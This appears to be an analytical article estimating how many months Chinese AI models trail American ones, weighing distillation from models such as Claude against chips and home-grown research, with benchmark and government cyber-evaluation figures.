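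All these figures compare models that the public can use. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, but the company didn't announce it until April, and then restricted access. If scaling01's trend lines hold, a Chinese model will reach Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. This projected gap is more uncertain, but it includes abilities that rivals can't yet copy because they can't query the model.

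### Larger gaps on new tests

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was only two months behind. CAISI found a longer lag using tests it had chosen in advance, some of which were not public. The table averages the six familiar public tests and lists the other three separately.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six public tests of science, mathematics and software repair | 88% | 87% | 92% |
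| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles (mostly not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive, security challenges (public) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 matched Opus 4.6 on the familiar tests and trailed it by 16 or 17 points on the two that developers couldn't easily prepare for. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Its developer, Z.AI, placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, far below the older Opus 4.6.

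Training aimed at well-known tests would explain this, but so would the fact that those tests are too easy for these models to show much difference between them. V4 also trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on the security challenges, even though those are public.

Yearly mathematics contests give a cleaner comparison, since each year's problems are new and about equally hard. In results from Artificial Analysis, seven Chinese models scored an average of 14 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while 12 Western models scored 4.5 points lower. But results from two other testers show a much smaller difference or almost none.

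Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that distillation was the cause. A student that had copied solutions to popular kinds of problems would probably do worse on unfamiliar ones, but so would a model whose developer had used reinforcement learning on old contest problems without any teacher.

### How much compute distillation can save

Chinese developers have much less compute than their American rivals. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Epoch AI considers three ways to make up for this: inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods, and training on the outputs of their models (distillation). Better methods help rich developers at least as much, and knowledge of methods spreads in both directions. Distillation is the most promising of the three because it mainly helps developers who are behind.

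According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-R1's students reached their scores on GPQA, the graduate science test, with several times less pretraining compute than other models would need, and their scores on the MATH test with several orders of magnitude less. Since the saving varies so much between the two benchmarks, neither figure is a good guide to the saving for general ability. From broader evidence, including Olmo 3 and OpenAI's mini models, Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. With a fourfold saving, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute would compete as if it had 40% of the rival's compute.

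Distillation doesn't take much data. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's students needed only about 4 billion tokens, while MiniMax could have collected 100 billion from Claude. The amount of text therefore probably didn't limit MiniMax.

A saving in compute can be converted into time. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of $g$ every year, a saving by a factor of $s$ is worth

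$$\frac{\log s}{\log g}\ \text{years}.$$

A threefold saving would be worth about nine and a half months at $g=4$ and six months at $g=9$. A developer four months behind with distillation would then be 10 to 14 months behind without it. These rates are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes the saving applies to all of a model's abilities. Even so, a saving too small to close a tenfold compute gap could be worth more time than the whole measured lag.

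### Distillation and other causes of progress

The US government takes a stronger view than Epoch AI. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, as AsiaOne reported. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

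The usual order of training supports the second view. Developers mostly use a teacher's answers early in fine-tuning, to give the model a basic ability to reason at length. Much of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, which requires varied tasks and reliable checks. These are often harder to get than a first few correct answers, and a collection of Claude's answers doesn't supply them. Epoch AI also thinks that developers who distil will still need large-scale reinforcement learning.

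A developer that lost access to its teacher could start from its own model's correct answers, as in STaR, or pay experts to write solutions. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning without any prepared reasoning examples. Losing access should therefore make training slower and more expensive but not stop it.

Still, distillation can give a model a large head start. In DeepSeek's control run, a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning alone performed far worse than its distilled counterpart. A teacher can also help during reinforcement learning, for example by grading answers, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way. Even R1-Zero may have been influenced by a teacher, since its base model was trained on a web crawl that contained answers from OpenAI's models.

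The history of the gap fits poorly with the government's view. According to SCSP's approximate chart readings, the American lead on Epoch AI's index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to 9 by November 2025. US agencies say the distillation campaigns have been going on since at least late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before the period they describe, and the gap widened during it. Earlier undetected copying could have contributed to the narrowing. SCSP cautions that benchmark data can't separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains due to distillation.

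Chips are another possible cause of the gap. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in data centres outside China were crucial for developing Kimi K3. Meta had plenty of chips, and its Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was 71 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek-R1. But Amazon's Ergo shows that having chips doesn't guarantee a short lag. scaling01 notes that catching up is also easier than leading, because the leaders' products show which abilities are achievable.

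### Kimi K3 on security tests

One way to test for distillation is to look at subjects where the teacher refuses to help. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a student of Claude would have few such answers to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on security.

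*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes, compared Kimi K3 with leading American models. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. Those models gained the ability to run arbitrary code on 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

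This fits the distillation account, but the 44-point difference on ExploitBench makes Kimi K3's weakness look more unusual than it is. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both public models less than three months older than Kimi K3, scored 41% and 38% on the same benchmark in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. The leaders had improved very quickly, so a model several months behind could trail them by a wide margin. The institutes also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the test, so they compared Kimi K3 with abilities that ordinary users and would-be distillers can't fully reach.

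There are other explanations too. Moonshot may not have trained Kimi K3 much on security, since none of the 35 benchmarks it published covers the subject. Kimi K3 may also struggle with very hard problems in general. It did poorly on FrontierMath, and Claude doesn't refuse to answer mathematics questions.

GLM-5.2 offers more evidence, because US agencies have accused Z.AI of distilling Claude as well, but the result depends on the security test. If blocked answers were the cause, GLM-5.2 should be further behind in security than overall. CAISI found the opposite. GLM-5.2's security skills matched those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, while its overall ability was six months behind. But according to scaling01, it only equalled Claude Opus 4.5 on UK AISI's simulated networks, a lag of nearly seven months.

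### A student that beat its alleged teacher

In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. The next day, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) gave a counterexample in which Z.AI's GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, outperformed it on ten private security scenarios.

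In each scenario, a model had to find and exploit a real vulnerability that Lebovic's team had discovered, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. The vulnerabilities weren't public, so neither developer could have trained on them. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also regularly beat Opus 4.6. An earlier model, Qwen 3.5 397B, had done much worse despite good scores on public benchmarks, so the White House's description fit at least one recent Chinese model.

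Ten scenarios is a small sample, and Lebovic cautions that they don't represent a model's full range of abilities. Refusals might also have lowered Opus 4.6's score. On Epoch AI's much broader index, GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 and Opus 4.6 scored 155.3. The White House was probably right about this student's overall performance but wrong to imply that a distilled model's strengths are limited to well-known benchmarks. The newer American models Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better than GLM-5.1 on Lebovic's scenarios too.

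GLM-5.1 could have learned from its alleged teacher, Opus 4.6, and still outscored it. A student can combine a teacher's answers with its own pretraining and later reinforcement learning, as Inkling did with answers from Kimi K2.5. But if Opus 4.6 was the teacher, copying its answers can't by itself explain GLM-5.1's higher score, so Z.AI must have added something or used other teachers as well.

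### Measuring the lag after access ends

The most informative evidence would be how the lag changes when developers lose access to their teacher models. They may already be losing it. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation have helped to delay it, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters.

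A single delay is weak evidence, and GLM-5.5 could be late for ordinary technical reasons, since it has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as Z.AI's latest released model. A US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad also took effect on 19 November. Moonshot expects that losing all such access would lengthen the interval between its major models from six months to a year or more. A longer lag in 2027 could therefore come from the loss of chips, the loss of teachers or both.

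Developers can also change teachers. According to a Reuters report cited in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot began distilling Google and Meta models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. If the new teachers are nearly as good, the lag might barely change even though distillation matters a great deal.

Comparing subjects within the same models would reduce these problems. Suppose American developers began to block answers about chemistry but not about programming, and a Chinese developer's lag then grew from five months to nine in chemistry and from five to six in programming. A chip shortage should slow progress in both subjects, so the extra three months in chemistry would be a rough estimate of how much the blocked answers had shortened the lag. The analyst would need new, unpublished tests in both subjects and would have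 to check that the developer hadn't moved its effort from one subject to the other.

The developers accused of distillation could measure its effect more directly by training a smaller version of a current model twice, with and without a rival model's answers, and then applying the same reinforcement learning to both copies. If reinforcement learning removed most of the initial difference between the copies, distillation would mainly have saved time and compute.

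Distillation's share of the gap would matter even if American developers slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese models' abilities into a home-grown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation, smuggled chips and purchased training tasks. They argue that the current lag matters less than how the gap would change during a slowdown. Chinese developers could continue their own research, but they would have no new, stronger American models to copy. The more their recent progress has depended on new teachers, the more slowly they would catch up.
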